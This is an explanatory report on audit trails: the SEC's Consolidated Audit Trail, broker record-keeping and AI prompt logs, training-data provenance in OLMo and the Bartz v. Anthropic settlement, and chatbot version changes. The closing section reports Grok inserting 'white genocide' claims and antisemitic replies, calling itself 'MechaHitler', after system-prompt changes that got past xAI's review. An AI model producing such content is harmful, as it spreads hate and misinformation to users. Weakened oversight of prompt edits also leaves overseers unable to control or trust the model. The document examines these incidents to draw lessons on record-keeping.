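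In December 2025, shortly before that order, the exchanges had asked for views on abolishing the anonymous customer identifier too. Industry representatives raised concerns that regulators who could not follow a customer through the CAT would send brokers more requests. The New York Stock Exchange had already said that it needed the identifiers for its own regulatory duties, and the SEC has kept them.

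### What investigators have used it for

Better Markets cites three cases in which the SEC publicly credited the CAT. In 2022, the SEC charged an employee of a large asset manager and an associate with front-running. The employee allegedly told the associate about the firm's large trades in advance, and the associate traded first, for profits of at least $47 million. In 2024, the SEC charged a Florida man with making more than $380,000 by spoofing thinly traded securities. In 2025, it charged two employees of a company that helps businesses with public filings. They allegedly traded on clients' confidential news at least 13 times and made over $2 million.

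According to Better Markets, the SEC could not have uncovered this misconduct without the CAT. The announcements it quotes credit staff with using CAT data, but do not say that staff had no other way to build the cases. The claim is most convincing for the spoofing case, because blue sheets do not include cancelled orders and the man sometimes spread his trading across several brokers. But some of the accounts were in other people's names, so the customer identifier alone would not have linked those accounts to him. The insider-trading case depended on completed trades, which blue sheets do include, though staff would have needed to know which brokers to ask. None of the three cases involved a market-wide collapse like the one that prompted the system.

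Better Markets also defends the CAT's cost. The securities industry earned more than $75 billion before tax in 2024, so even the original 2025 budget was about a third of one per cent of its profits. The group then multiplies the 202 federal securities and investment fraud cases sentenced in 2025 by their median loss of about $3.7 million to get more than $750 million. This shows that fraud is expensive, but justifying the CAT on this basis would also require an estimate of how much fraud it prevents or helps to punish, which the calculation doesn't include.

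### Shorter retention and a change of owner

On 27 March 2026 the SEC (2026) approved another round of cuts. The exchanges may now delete all CAT data older than three years. They no longer have to report messages they rejected, and they have to produce interim links between orders only if a regulator asks. The changes also remove some of the search tool's functions and cap spending. The SEC expects savings of $50 million to $70 million a year against the 2025 budget. Of that, $19.4 million to $24.1 million is new, and the rest comes from relief it had already granted.

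The three-year limit is the cut most likely to hamper investigations. Better Markets points out that the SEC generally has five years to bring a securities fraud case. If a suspicion arises in the fourth year, the linked record of the orders may already be gone. Brokers must keep their own records, but investigators would again have to collect them firm by firm. Market makers' options quotes are kept for only six months, but there is a better case for deleting them because they are among the bulkiest data in the system.

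In April 2026 the SEC issued a concept release seeking public comment on whether regulators need the CAT at all, what it should collect and who should run it. The industry's responses were fairly consistent on who should run it. SIFMA, the main trade association for US securities firms, recommends in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that the agency pay for the system through its own budget request to Congress. *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* (Atkins, 2026), an August letter to the committee that runs the CAT, lists lower costs and the end of personal-data reporting as the SEC's achievements so far.

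The SEC proposed the larger change on 20 November 2026. The SEC would repeal Rule 613 and take over the CAT with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data as before, but to the SEC or a body it chooses. Legis1 reports that FINRA, Nasdaq, Cboe and the trading firm Citadel had also supported public funding. The comment period runs until 25 January 2027, so the proposal may still change.

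Randall reports that the plan is meant to cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million. Taxpayers would bear part of any saving to the industry. Public funding could still bring some discipline, because the SEC sets the system's requirements and would have to defend the system in its own budget. Public funding would do less for privacy. The American Securities Association welcomed the proposal, but a group worried about government surveillance has reason to be uneasy about a government agency owning the database.

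### Late building and over-collection

The delay after 2010 arose partly because firms had built their systems separately and these had to be connected. Industry groups told the SEC in 2023 that two-sided reporting might have worked better if brokers had based their reports on the standard electronic messages they use to send orders. Many reports came instead from "ticket" systems later in the process. Meta similarly found, when labelling data, that it is easier to capture a fact where it first arises than to recover it from a later copy.

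The audit trails of 1996 and 2000 were early, but regulators could not combine them into a picture of the whole market because organisations had not agreed on identifiers and formats. An earlier start would therefore not have been enough by itself. Companies that build AI systems from one another's models and tools are in a similar position. If a bank's assistant calls a provider's model, which calls a third company's search tool, each company may keep an excellent log, but an investigator will struggle to combine the logs unless the companies pass a shared identifier along with each request and keep their clocks synchronised. They can do both without pooling the contents of customers' conversations.

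Over-collection has a different cause, and starting sooner could have made it worse. If the SEC had approved the same plan ten years earlier, the exchanges would have had ten more years to gather social security numbers. The agency later found that a derived code was enough to follow a customer's trading. An earlier forecast of data volumes would also have been no more likely to anticipate the growth in options quotes. To prevent over-collection, someone had to ask which investigation would need each field and whether it belonged in the central database.

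One obscure requirement of the CAT shows how specific those questions have to be. Brokers can give an exchange standing instructions through the settings of the connection, or port, they use to send orders. For example, a broker can set a port so that the exchange does not route any order sent through it elsewhere. The setting affects what happens to the order but does not usually appear in the order message. Rule 613 required both the sender and the receiver to report it. Senders often had no record of it, and the SEC concluded that adding it would probably take a costly industry-wide effort. In 2023 the SEC exempted senders from reporting six such settings, and in January 2026 it extended the exemption to port settings generally. The receiver still has to report them.

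A port setting resembles an AI system's configuration because it shapes the result without being part of the request. Without a record of the setting, investigators could not have explained why an exchange handled an order as it did, but a second copy added little. The SEC kept only the copy held by the firm that applied the setting. For an AI system, the deployer would record its own system prompt and filters, and the provider would record any instructions or filters it adds.

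## Brokers' records: unalterable storage and unrecorded messages

The Consolidated Audit Trail tracks orders through the market, but it does not record what a broker told a customer or what colleagues wrote to each other about a trade. Investigators depend on brokers' own files for that information. The SEC's Rule 17a-4 sets out which files brokers must keep, for how long and in what kind of storage. From 2021 the SEC penalised many firms because their staff had done business in messages that were never saved in those files.

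### Which records, and for how long

The current text of the rule, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, sets a minimum retention period for each kind of record. These are some of them:

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Main ledgers of trades and customer accounts | 6 years |
| Communications about the firm's business, written agreements, bank statements | 3 years |
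| Terms on which a customer opened and held an account | 6 years after the account closes |
| Compliance and supervision manuals | 3 years after the firm stops using them |
| Reports on unusual activity in customer accounts | 18 months |
| Articles of incorporation, minute books | Life of the firm |

A firm does not have to store the reports on unusual activity if it can regenerate them on request. If it has since changed its software so much that it cannot reproduce a report in any form, it must give regulators the parameters it used at the time.

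The entry on communications has caused the most trouble. It covers everything the firm sends or receives "relating to its business as such", including internal memos. *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Sidley, notes that the phrase has been in the rule since 1961 and that the SEC has never defined it.

### Two ways to protect a record

In 1997 the SEC required brokers who kept these records in digital form to use storage that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as "write once, read many" or WORM. The SEC (2022) explained that it had meant the rule to be neutral about technology but had been guided by the optical disks of the time, such as CD-ROMs. A firm that wanted to use anything other than optical disks had to give its examining authority 90 days' notice.

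Brokers came to run their businesses on databases that change with every transaction, and WORM storage became a second system to maintain. Fidelity told the SEC that WORM records were hard to search. American Funds Distributors described copying records from the systems its staff used daily into a less convenient one. The SEC acknowledged that its examiners usually took records from the business systems and used the WORM copy only if they suspected that someone had altered a record. The copy may still be worth keeping as a safeguard against falsification, even if examiners rarely need it.

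Trade associations petitioned in 2017 for a looser standard that would require firms to have only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted a result that an examiner could test. In October 2022 it accepted a second design, which lets people change or delete a record as long as the system can recreate the original. The system must log every change and deletion, with the date, the time and, "if applicable", the identity of the individual responsible.

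Suppose a clerk notes on Monday that a customer bought 1,000 shares at $20.15. On Tuesday she discovers that the price was $20.51 and corrects the note.

With WORM storage, Monday's note stays unchanged and the clerk files a second note with the new price. The firm must also have a way to track who entered each record and each change. An investigator who opens the store finds both prices and has to work out that the later note replaces the earlier one.

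With an audit trail, the clerk changes the price on the note to $20.51 in the system she normally uses. The system keeps the old price, the time of the edit and her name. If she corrects the note again on Wednesday, the system must be able to recreate Tuesday's version as well as Monday's. Goodwin's *SEC Revamps Broker-Dealer Recordkeeping Requirements; "Audit Trail" Alternative Replaces "WORM" Format* (2022) explains that the requirement covers interim versions.

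The audit trail is more useful for an honest correction, because it shows both the change and who made it. The SEC intended it to protect records as well as WORM does, and an examiner can test it by asking for Monday's note. But this test works only for changes the trail has recorded. An administrator who could switch off or edit the trail might alter the price undetected, unless the trail was itself tamper-evident. WORM storage resists such tampering better, but only once a record is in it. Brokers described their WORM stores to the SEC as snapshots of the live systems. If the clerk had corrected her note before the snapshot, the store might have held only the second price.

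### Business on personal phones

Neither design protects a message that never enters the system. In December 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because employees had discussed the firm's business by text, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm had not kept the messages. In September 2022 another 16 Wall Street firms settled similar charges for more than $1.1 billion. In both rounds the firms admitted the facts in the SEC's orders and acknowledged that they had broken the record-keeping rules. Their admissions covered missing records and poor supervision, not fraud.

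SIFMA puts the total penalties in the SEC's cases at more than $2.2 billion, according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*, while Sidley gives "over $1.1 billion" for cases brought by the SEC and FINRA from 2022. Sidley's figure probably omits the later rounds, since the September 2022 settlements alone came to that much.

The last group of settlements came in January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, with penalties from $600,000 to $12 million. In *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, Choe and Patrone (March 2026) reported that the SEC had brought no similar actions since. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce had criticised the campaign as overreach. FINRA continued to fine firms and individuals, according to Global Relay's *FINRA 2026 Oversight Report flags GenAI, recordkeeping, and cybersecurity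 risks*. Global Relay sells archiving services, so it benefits if brokers remain worried.

The legal duty also remains in force. The SEC sued Arete Wealth Management, which argued that "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague and that some of its staff's texts, including those about compliance, fell outside the rule. A federal court in Illinois rejected the argument in February 2026, according to Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses*.

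These cases are good evidence that a record system fails when work moves to a channel it does not cover. Better storage would not have helped, because the firms had not captured the messages. A firm can fix this by forbidding the channel or archiving it. FINRA allows personal devices for business use, but JD Supra's *Dance Like No One Is Watching* notes that firms must still retain the messages.

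Brokers object that the rule covers too much for any firm to comply with fully. Choe and Patrone relay industry observers' complaint that treating all electronic messages alike had turned "every hallway conversation" into a record. SIFMA says the SEC applied a strict liability standard, under which a firm's good-faith efforts to comply did not count. The objection has some merit, because staff have less reason to take a rule seriously if it covers a text about running late for a meeting as well as one about a trade. But the firms' admissions concerned business messages, many of which a narrower rule would still have covered.

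### Prompts, meeting summaries and agents' messages

AI tools give brokers' staff another unrecorded channel. When an employee puts a work question to a chatbot on a personal account, the firm has no copy of the exchange. The law firm Debevoise, in its briefing *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), advises firms to provide approved tools to reduce "off-channel GenAI usage", using the term "off-channel" from the messaging cases.

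Diamond and Sheridan imagine a compliance officer who asks his personal ChatGPT to draft a procedure for supervising employees' own trades. The firm adopts the draft, which lacks some key elements. FINRA later asks who wrote it, but the officer has kept neither his prompts nor ChatGPT's responses. Whether the firm has broken Rule 17a-4 depends on whether the exchange was a "communication" and whether it concerned the firm's "business as such". Neither the SEC nor FINRA has settled this.

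The case against keeping prompts is that they are commands to software rather than communications between people. On this view, a prompt resembles a search query, and Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, notes that internet searches have not historically counted as records. Sidley also cites a 2001 SEC release under which the duty to preserve a message depends on its content and audience. That test is hard to apply when the audience is a machine.

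One reply from Diamond and Sheridan is that a prompt is indirectly a message to the AI company's employees, who may read it. This argument is too broad, because it would also make a search query a message to the search company's employees. Their argument from the rule's purpose is more persuasive. The officer's exchange with ChatGPT would show how much care he took over the procedure, much as a memo to a colleague would, and if firms need not keep such exchanges, staff can hide how they reached a decision. This is a good reason to keep prompts, but it concerns what the rule should cover more than what its words mean.

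The rules are clearer when AI output reaches customers. FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI wrote them, and Diamond and Sheridan add that firms must retain what a chatbot makes available to investors. For internal use, FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) repeats that its rules, including those on record-keeping, apply to AI as they do to any technology. Brokers must therefore follow a rule whose scope is uncertain, and the specific advice they have, such as storing prompt and output logs, is not binding.

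AI notetakers raise a different problem because they create a written summary of an in-person conversation that might otherwise have left nothing to archive, and they may email that summary to the client. In InvestmentNews' *AI meeting notetakers spark hidden compliance risks for RIAs* (2026), the compliance lawyer Leila Shaver advises investment advisers, who work under a separate SEC record-keeping rule, to switch off the automatic emails and have a person review each summary before it goes out. These steps prevent an inaccurate summary from reaching a client, but if the reviewer edits the summary, the firm has two versions and must decide whether the unedited one is also a record.

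If an agent emails a customer, FINRA's position on AI-written communications appears to cover the message. Messages between two agents inside a firm are harder to classify, because they could be equivalent to internal memos or merely steps in a computation. The audit-trail design also requires the identity of the "individual" who changes a record, and it is unclear how that applies if an agent corrects the clerk's trade note. BNY has a practical answer. According to Saurack, the bank gives each of its 134 "digital employees" its own login and a human manager. With separate logins, the bank's logs can distinguish an agent's edit from a person's.

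FINRA's advice on AI agents has become more specific over the past year. In its 2026 report, it warned that agents' multi-step reasoning could be difficult to trace and suggested that firms consider how to track what agents do. In its 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, it recommends logging agents' activity in detail and keeping them out of trading and payment systems, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

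The SEC may instead loosen its record-keeping rules. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had scheduled two record-keeping proposals for October, one of which would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such". Neither appears to have come out by early December. Sidley expects the proposals to narrow the rules, since the SEC has labelled both "deregulatory".

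SIFMA wants brokers to keep only written messages that deal substantively with their securities business and are sent to customers or between registered staff, according to a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Prompts are sent to an AI system, so SIFMA's definition would probably exempt most of them, including the compliance officer's exchange with ChatGPT. But FINRA would need that exchange to find out how the faulty procedure came about.

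Many firms are not waiting for an answer. Saurack reports that lawyers are advising them to treat prompt and output logs as business records, and he suggests keeping AI exchanges that involve customer information for the usual three years. If the SEC later exempts prompts, these firms can delete the logs, but a firm that kept nothing could not recreate them. Keeping logs carries legal risk as well as storage costs. Diamond and Sheridan cite a February 2026 ruling that documents a person obtained from an AI system were not protected by attorney-client privilege, even if the person later gave them to a lawyer. A firm's prompt logs could similarly be used as evidence against it.

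### Whether the 1997 standard helped early builders

A broker that installed WORM storage soon after 1997 did not have to replace it when the rule changed in 2022. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide for small firms, confirms that WORM remains an option. The broker could keep its old system or move to an audit trail in the software it already used, whichever was cheaper.

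Brokers bore the expense earlier, during the 25 years when the SEC accepted only WORM storage. LPL Financial, a large brokerage, told the SEC that WORM systems were expensive to build and maintain and were useful only for complying with Rule 17a-4. A broker that had anticipated the change in 1998 and built a good audit trail instead would have met the rule's purpose but violated its terms.

A company that keeps AI records before any law requires them is freer than those brokers were, because it can choose any storage from which it can recover the original. That is the one result that both the 1997 and the 2022 standards require, and that part of the law was fairly predictable. But the brokers' early spending on storage did not protect them from the messaging penalties, because their staff had moved to WhatsApp.

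## Training data: OLMo's open corpus and Anthropic's library of books

A developer cannot recover a list of its training texts from a finished model's weights, so the audit trail for training data has to start before training does. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, publishes the data it uses to train its OLMo language models and the steps it took to process that data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps its training data private, and outsiders learned about part of its book collection through a lawsuit.

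### How OLMoTrace finds a match

Anyone can download OLMo's training data, but it is too large to read in full. The data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in the model's answers that appear word for word in this data.

The tool first looks for the longest stretches of the answer that occur anywhere in the training data. A direct search would take far too long, because it would compare roughly L² stretches of an L-token answer with all N tokens of training data. The researchers therefore sorted the data in advance. They treated each token as the start of a passage and put all these passages in dictionary order. To check the answer from a given word onwards, the tool looks up where that text would fall in the order. One of the two neighbouring passages must share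 the longest opening with it, so a single lookup is enough. With the sorted index, the work grows only with L × log N.

Many of the matches are stock phrases, so the tool scores each match by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Long passages and rare words get low scores. The tool keeps the lowest-scoring matches, up to 5 per cent of the number of tokens in the answer (23 for an answer of 458 tokens). It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match, merges any overlaps, and ranks the documents by how well their wording fits the whole conversation. In a test on 98 conversations, the search took about 4.5 seconds per answer.

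In one example, OLMo gives the 1962 World's Fair as the reason for building Seattle's Space Needle. The tool finds the same wording in the training data and links to the web page it came from, so the user can judge whether that page is reliable.

### Why a match does not prove a cause

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of an answer. To prove causation, someone would have to show that the model would have answered differently without that document. OLMo could have learned about the Space Needle from any of several pages with the same sentence, or from a page that worded the fact differently. When the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits, but the phrase may well have appeared elsewhere in the training data too.

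The most direct way to test a document's effect on a model is to retrain the model without it, which is hardly practical for one web page among billions. Researchers have developed ways to estimate the effect instead. One family of methods, influence functions, uses the signals that adjust a model's weights during training, but Liu and colleagues consider it to require too much computation for trillions of tokens. *TRAK* (2023) tests such estimates on a much smaller problem. Researchers fine-tune a model on a set of abstracts, pick out facts that it gets right only afterwards, and score each method on whether it retrieves the abstracts that express those facts. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the model learned a fact from the abstracts as a group, but weaker evidence that it learned the fact from any single abstract.

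A failed search doesn't prove much either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which researchers renamed the variables in passages of code, then used OLMoTrace to search for the originals. The tool did well on seven-token passages, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a competing method did, because each new name interrupts the exact match.

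OLMo's openness is therefore most useful for the narrower question of whether a particular text was in the training data. EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish only a summary of their training content, which would rarely answer that question. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can also expose copyrighted text and personal information. An author who finds their novel in OLMo's data can prove it is there without a court order.

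### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies of books from two "shadow libraries", Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. It also bought print books and scanned them. In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company for copyright infringement.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* summarises Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling. He held that training AI on copyrighted books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, but left the piracy claims to a jury. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought. The legal status of two identical copies of a novel could therefore depend on where the company got them, and it could tell them apart only if it had a record of their provenance.

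The two sides agreed to settle in August 2025, before any trial. To divide the $1.5 billion fund, they needed a list of the books it covered. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets out the criteria:

- The book was in the versions of the two libraries that Anthropic downloaded.
- It had an ISBN, the standard number for published books, or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent.
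- Its owner had registered the copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication.

Metadata in the pirated collections and commercial book data linked files to ISBNs or ASINs, and those to copyright registrations. The final list had 482,460 works, counting each registration number as one work. That is a small fraction of the 7 million copies, presumably because the collections held many duplicates and books without a qualifying US registration.

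Counting by registration number prevents anyone from claiming twice for the same book, but it can leave books out. A class member told the court in May 2026 that some registrations cover several books, according to Courthouse News Service's *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026). The court overruled such objections because the settlement does not affect books not on the list, and their owners can still sue.

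The list was possible largely because publishers had assigned ISBNs, owners had registered copyrights, and the pirates had catalogued their files. Most web pages have no comparable records, so a developer that copies them without noting the address and date may have no outside catalogue to consult.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and entered final judgment. By April, owners had claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3 per cent. They will receive about $3,000 per work before costs and fees, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. Anthropic must destroy the pirated copies. Authors keep any claims about what its models write and about its conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. The authors' lawyers budgeted until February 2027 for the remaining work, which is mostly paying the claims and resolving disputes between co-owners.

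The case did not publicly resolve whether Anthropic trained Claude on pirated books. Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) reports that it did. In the settlement, Anthropic states that no part of either library was in the training data of any language model it released commercially. The statement does not cover models it trained but never released. Records of the files used in each training run could show which models were trained on the pirated books, but the public has only Anthropic's statement.

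### Whether good records are a liability

A company that documents its sources carefully also creates evidence for anyone who wants to sue it, which is probably the strongest objection to keeping audit trails voluntarily. The Bartz settlement came to roughly $3,000 per book. When Martínez-Olguín set the lawyers' fees, she wrote that any adequate counsel would be expected to enlarge the class through discovery, the process by which each side obtains the other's documents. A former Facebook employee had similarly said that ignorance about its data gave Meta legal cover.

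The objection is partly right. If Anthropic had kept no trace of which files it downloaded, the authors would have found it harder to prove which books were among them, and the company might have paid less. But it paid for the downloading, which the records did not cause. The records also helped its defence, because Anthropic did better on the books it had bought than on the ones it had pirated, and a developer with a single unlabelled folder could not have claimed that advantage. With a definite list, the company also knew exactly which claims its $1.5 billion had settled.

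Destroying evidence is riskier than keeping it. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party should have kept because it was in a lawsuit or could anticipate one. If the records were lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and they cannot be restored or replaced, a US federal court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the court may presume the lost records were unfavourable, instruct the jury to do the same, or decide the case against that party.

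This reply is weaker than advocates of record-keeping might like, because the rule applies only to lost records, and a company that never recorded its sources, and had no duty to, has lost none. The company would still have to answer for any traces the downloads left in network logs, invoices and staff emails, and it would have little evidence to respond with.

Records are therefore worth keeping for a developer that intends to obtain its data lawfully, but may not be for one that already knows its sources are unlawful. If so, the developers whose records outsiders most need will be the least likely to keep them voluntarily. That is a reason to require records by law, but it doesn't give a careful company a reason to wait for the requirement.

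### Recovering sources later

An audit of public datasets gives some idea of how much a developer could reconstruct if it put off keeping records. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) examined 44 collections containing 1,858 datasets that developers use to fine-tune language models. Experts chose the collections for their popularity, and people with legal and AI expertise then traced each dataset's sources and licence, with some help from software.

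On popular hosting sites, about 70 per cent of the datasets had no licence listed, and the sites' licence information had an error rate of more than 50 per cent. By going back to the original sources, the auditors reduced the share without a licence to about 30 per cent. Reconstructing records later can therefore work, but it took specialists, and they could not find a licence for every dataset. Some creators may never have chosen one.

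These datasets were also among the easier ones to trace because they were public, widely used and much smaller than the data for pre-training, the first stage of training, which accounts for more than 99 per cent of OLMo's tokens. A company trying to trace text that a former employee collected from the web five years ago would have less information. If it had relied on the hosting sites' labels in the meantime, it might also have trained models on data whose licence forbade that use.

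### Which models a deletion order reaches

A regulator may order a company to delete improperly obtained data and the models trained on it. In January 2021 the FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever and developed face recognition technology. The settlement required Everalbum to delete its "Affected Work Product", meaning any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users (quoted in Haislmaier and Sudentas, 2021).

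The law firm Weil (2021) notes that the FTC had previously let companies keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the underlying data. There was an exception before Everalbum, though. Digiday points out that the FTC's 2019 order against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica also covered algorithms that came partly from the Facebook data it had collected.

The words "in part" make it essential to record a model's lineage. Suppose a company trained one face recognition model on users' photos and a second only on licensed photos, then made a third by further training the first model's weights on the licensed photos. Under a definition like Everalbum's, the company would have to delete the first and third models. But if its records covered only the last stage of training, the third model would appear to have been trained only on licensed photos.

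A company with no records could not show that the second model was clean either, so it would have to delete a lawful product or risk breaching the order. A lineage graph like Meta's could provide that proof.

Even complete lineage would not settle every case. If the company had used the first model to sort the licensed photos before training a fourth, lawyers could still argue about whether it had developed the fourth "using" the users' data, but they would know what the company had done. The Bartz settlement avoided such questions by applying only to the pirated files. One objector wanted the court to order Anthropic to delete its models, but the court said the settlement could not provide that.

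Soon after the Everalbum announcement, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) advised AI developers to consider the provenance of their data carefully. The case for keeping records early is stronger for a company that might face such an order than it is in copyright, because good lineage records limit how much data and how many models the company must destroy, while in a copyright suit they may increase the damages.

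### The dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 copies of the model, working as agents, searched a DNA database for 21 hours and noticed a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for a known enzyme. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, though Anthropic did not know what the new system does. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) credits Claude with the find and says the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction".

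Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected within days. He said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes since 2022 and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published. They had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. He told CNN that he had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account, and that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

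Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) also quotes statements that both sides gave to The New York Times. Mestre was concerned that "this information was used to train future versions of the models". Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre later told CNN that he was not accusing the company of deliberately taking his work and could not prove that it had. He thought it more likely that prior scientific knowledge and human direction had played a larger part than Anthropic's description suggested.

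His unpublished work, or knowledge like it, could have reached the project in several ways, and each would leave a different record:

| Possible route | Record that could test it | What the record might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic trained the model on his conversations | Lineage from user accounts to training data, with each account's settings by date | Text that someone had copied elsewhere without its source |
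| The biology team read his conversations | A log of every time staff opened stored conversations | Access by a route that the company did not log |
| Staff learned of the topic from an analysis of many users' chats | A log of such analyses and who received the results | Which user's chats had drawn attention to the topic |
| Scientists steered the agents towards the system | Prompts, supplied files and the agents' action logs | What the scientists already knew when they wrote the prompts |
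| The model had learned from related published work | A searchable index of the training data | Whether that work caused the discovery |

Anthropic's two denials directly address the first two routes. The third is less familiar. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of a report in Science, explains that patterns across many conversations could reveal which problems scientists are close to solving, without anyone reading a manuscript. For example, a small group that keeps asking about an unusual enzyme would stand out. The report describes this as a possible risk but offers no evidence that it happened here. A promise not to train on conversations would not necessarily rule out this risk.

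Anthropic has offered some evidence on the fourth route from its own action logs. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues cite session transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA sequences directly and recognised the unusual repeats. The transcripts are good evidence of how the agents noticed the pattern during the search, but they don't explain why the agents were searching that family of enzymes. The company's scientists chose the family, and the agents' transcripts cannot show what influenced that choice.

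The fifth route needs no private information. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues in a Chinese newspaper report on the dispute (Zhang, 2026, *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验*) that models can increasingly reach such results from accumulated public knowledge, even if they have never seen a scientist's private data. In his view, a close resemblance between two findings is weak evidence that one came from the other.

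A similar dispute in mathematics had begun two weeks earlier. OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a famous problem about fluid flow, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether his work with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, could have contributed. OpenAI said it had investigated and confirmed that his and his collaborator's recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the result. Dates can sometimes settle such a question, because a conversation cannot influence a model whose training has already ended. Dates would help less in Mestre's case, because Mestre's team had been using Claude for years.

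Anthropic holds nearly all the records in the table, and it could not simply publish its users' conversations as the Allen Institute publishes OLMo's data. It could let an independent auditor search the training data for passages from Mestre's drafts, much as OLMoTrace does, and check the access logs for his account. An exact match would show that his text had reached the training data. If the auditor found no match, that would support Anthropic's denial, but the data could still contain a paraphrase.

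Mestre can do more to establish who saw the repeats first. Research POP notes that scientists can keep their own record, outside the AI provider's platform, of when they developed an idea. Dated drafts in a university archive could show that his team had described the system before September 2026, whether or not Anthropic opens its logs.

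## Model versions: unexplained changes in Grok, ChatGPT and Claude

Training records show what went into a model, but not which version answered users on a given day or what instructions it had been given. In 2025 three AI companies had to explain sudden changes in their chatbots. xAI, Elon Musk's company, blamed the instructions given to Grok. OpenAI blamed new weights in ChatGPT, and Anthropic blamed the software and routing that served Claude. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, though outsiders could check parts of it.

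### Grok's instructions

In May 2025 Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects. According to xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat quotes in full, someone had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to make it give a specific response on a political topic, bypassing the company's review of prompt changes.

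xAI published this statement two days after the edit, so it evidently had a record that dated the change. But it did not name the person, publish the altered text or explain how the edit got past review. Nor did it clarify whether the same edit was behind Grok's comments questioning the Holocaust death toll, according to The Decoder (2025). With the altered text, outsiders could have run a Grok model with and without it and compared the answers.

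xAI had blamed an unapproved edit once before. In February, Grok briefly censored sources that discussed Musk and President Trump spreading misinformation, and a co-founder attributed this to a rogue employee, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recalls. xAI could find such edits afterwards, but its approval process had now failed to stop two of them. After the second, it promised tighter checks and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code that keeps a dated history of every change.

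In July Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Outsiders could see that xAI had just changed Grok's published prompt, and Fortune (2025) quoted a programmer who linked an apparent rightward tilt in Grok's answers to new instructions about media bias and "politically incorrect" views. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's different explanation, that an update to other code had begun adding old instructions to Grok's prompt at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

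xAI's engineers noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. They then ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and seeing how the answers change, and identified three lines as the main culprits. These told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, they led Grok to reinforce whatever hateful views were already in a thread.

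The engineers made good use of the configuration record by testing the exact instructions on a model to look for a cause, instead of relying on the timing. Their explanation may still be incomplete, because Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without prompting from users.

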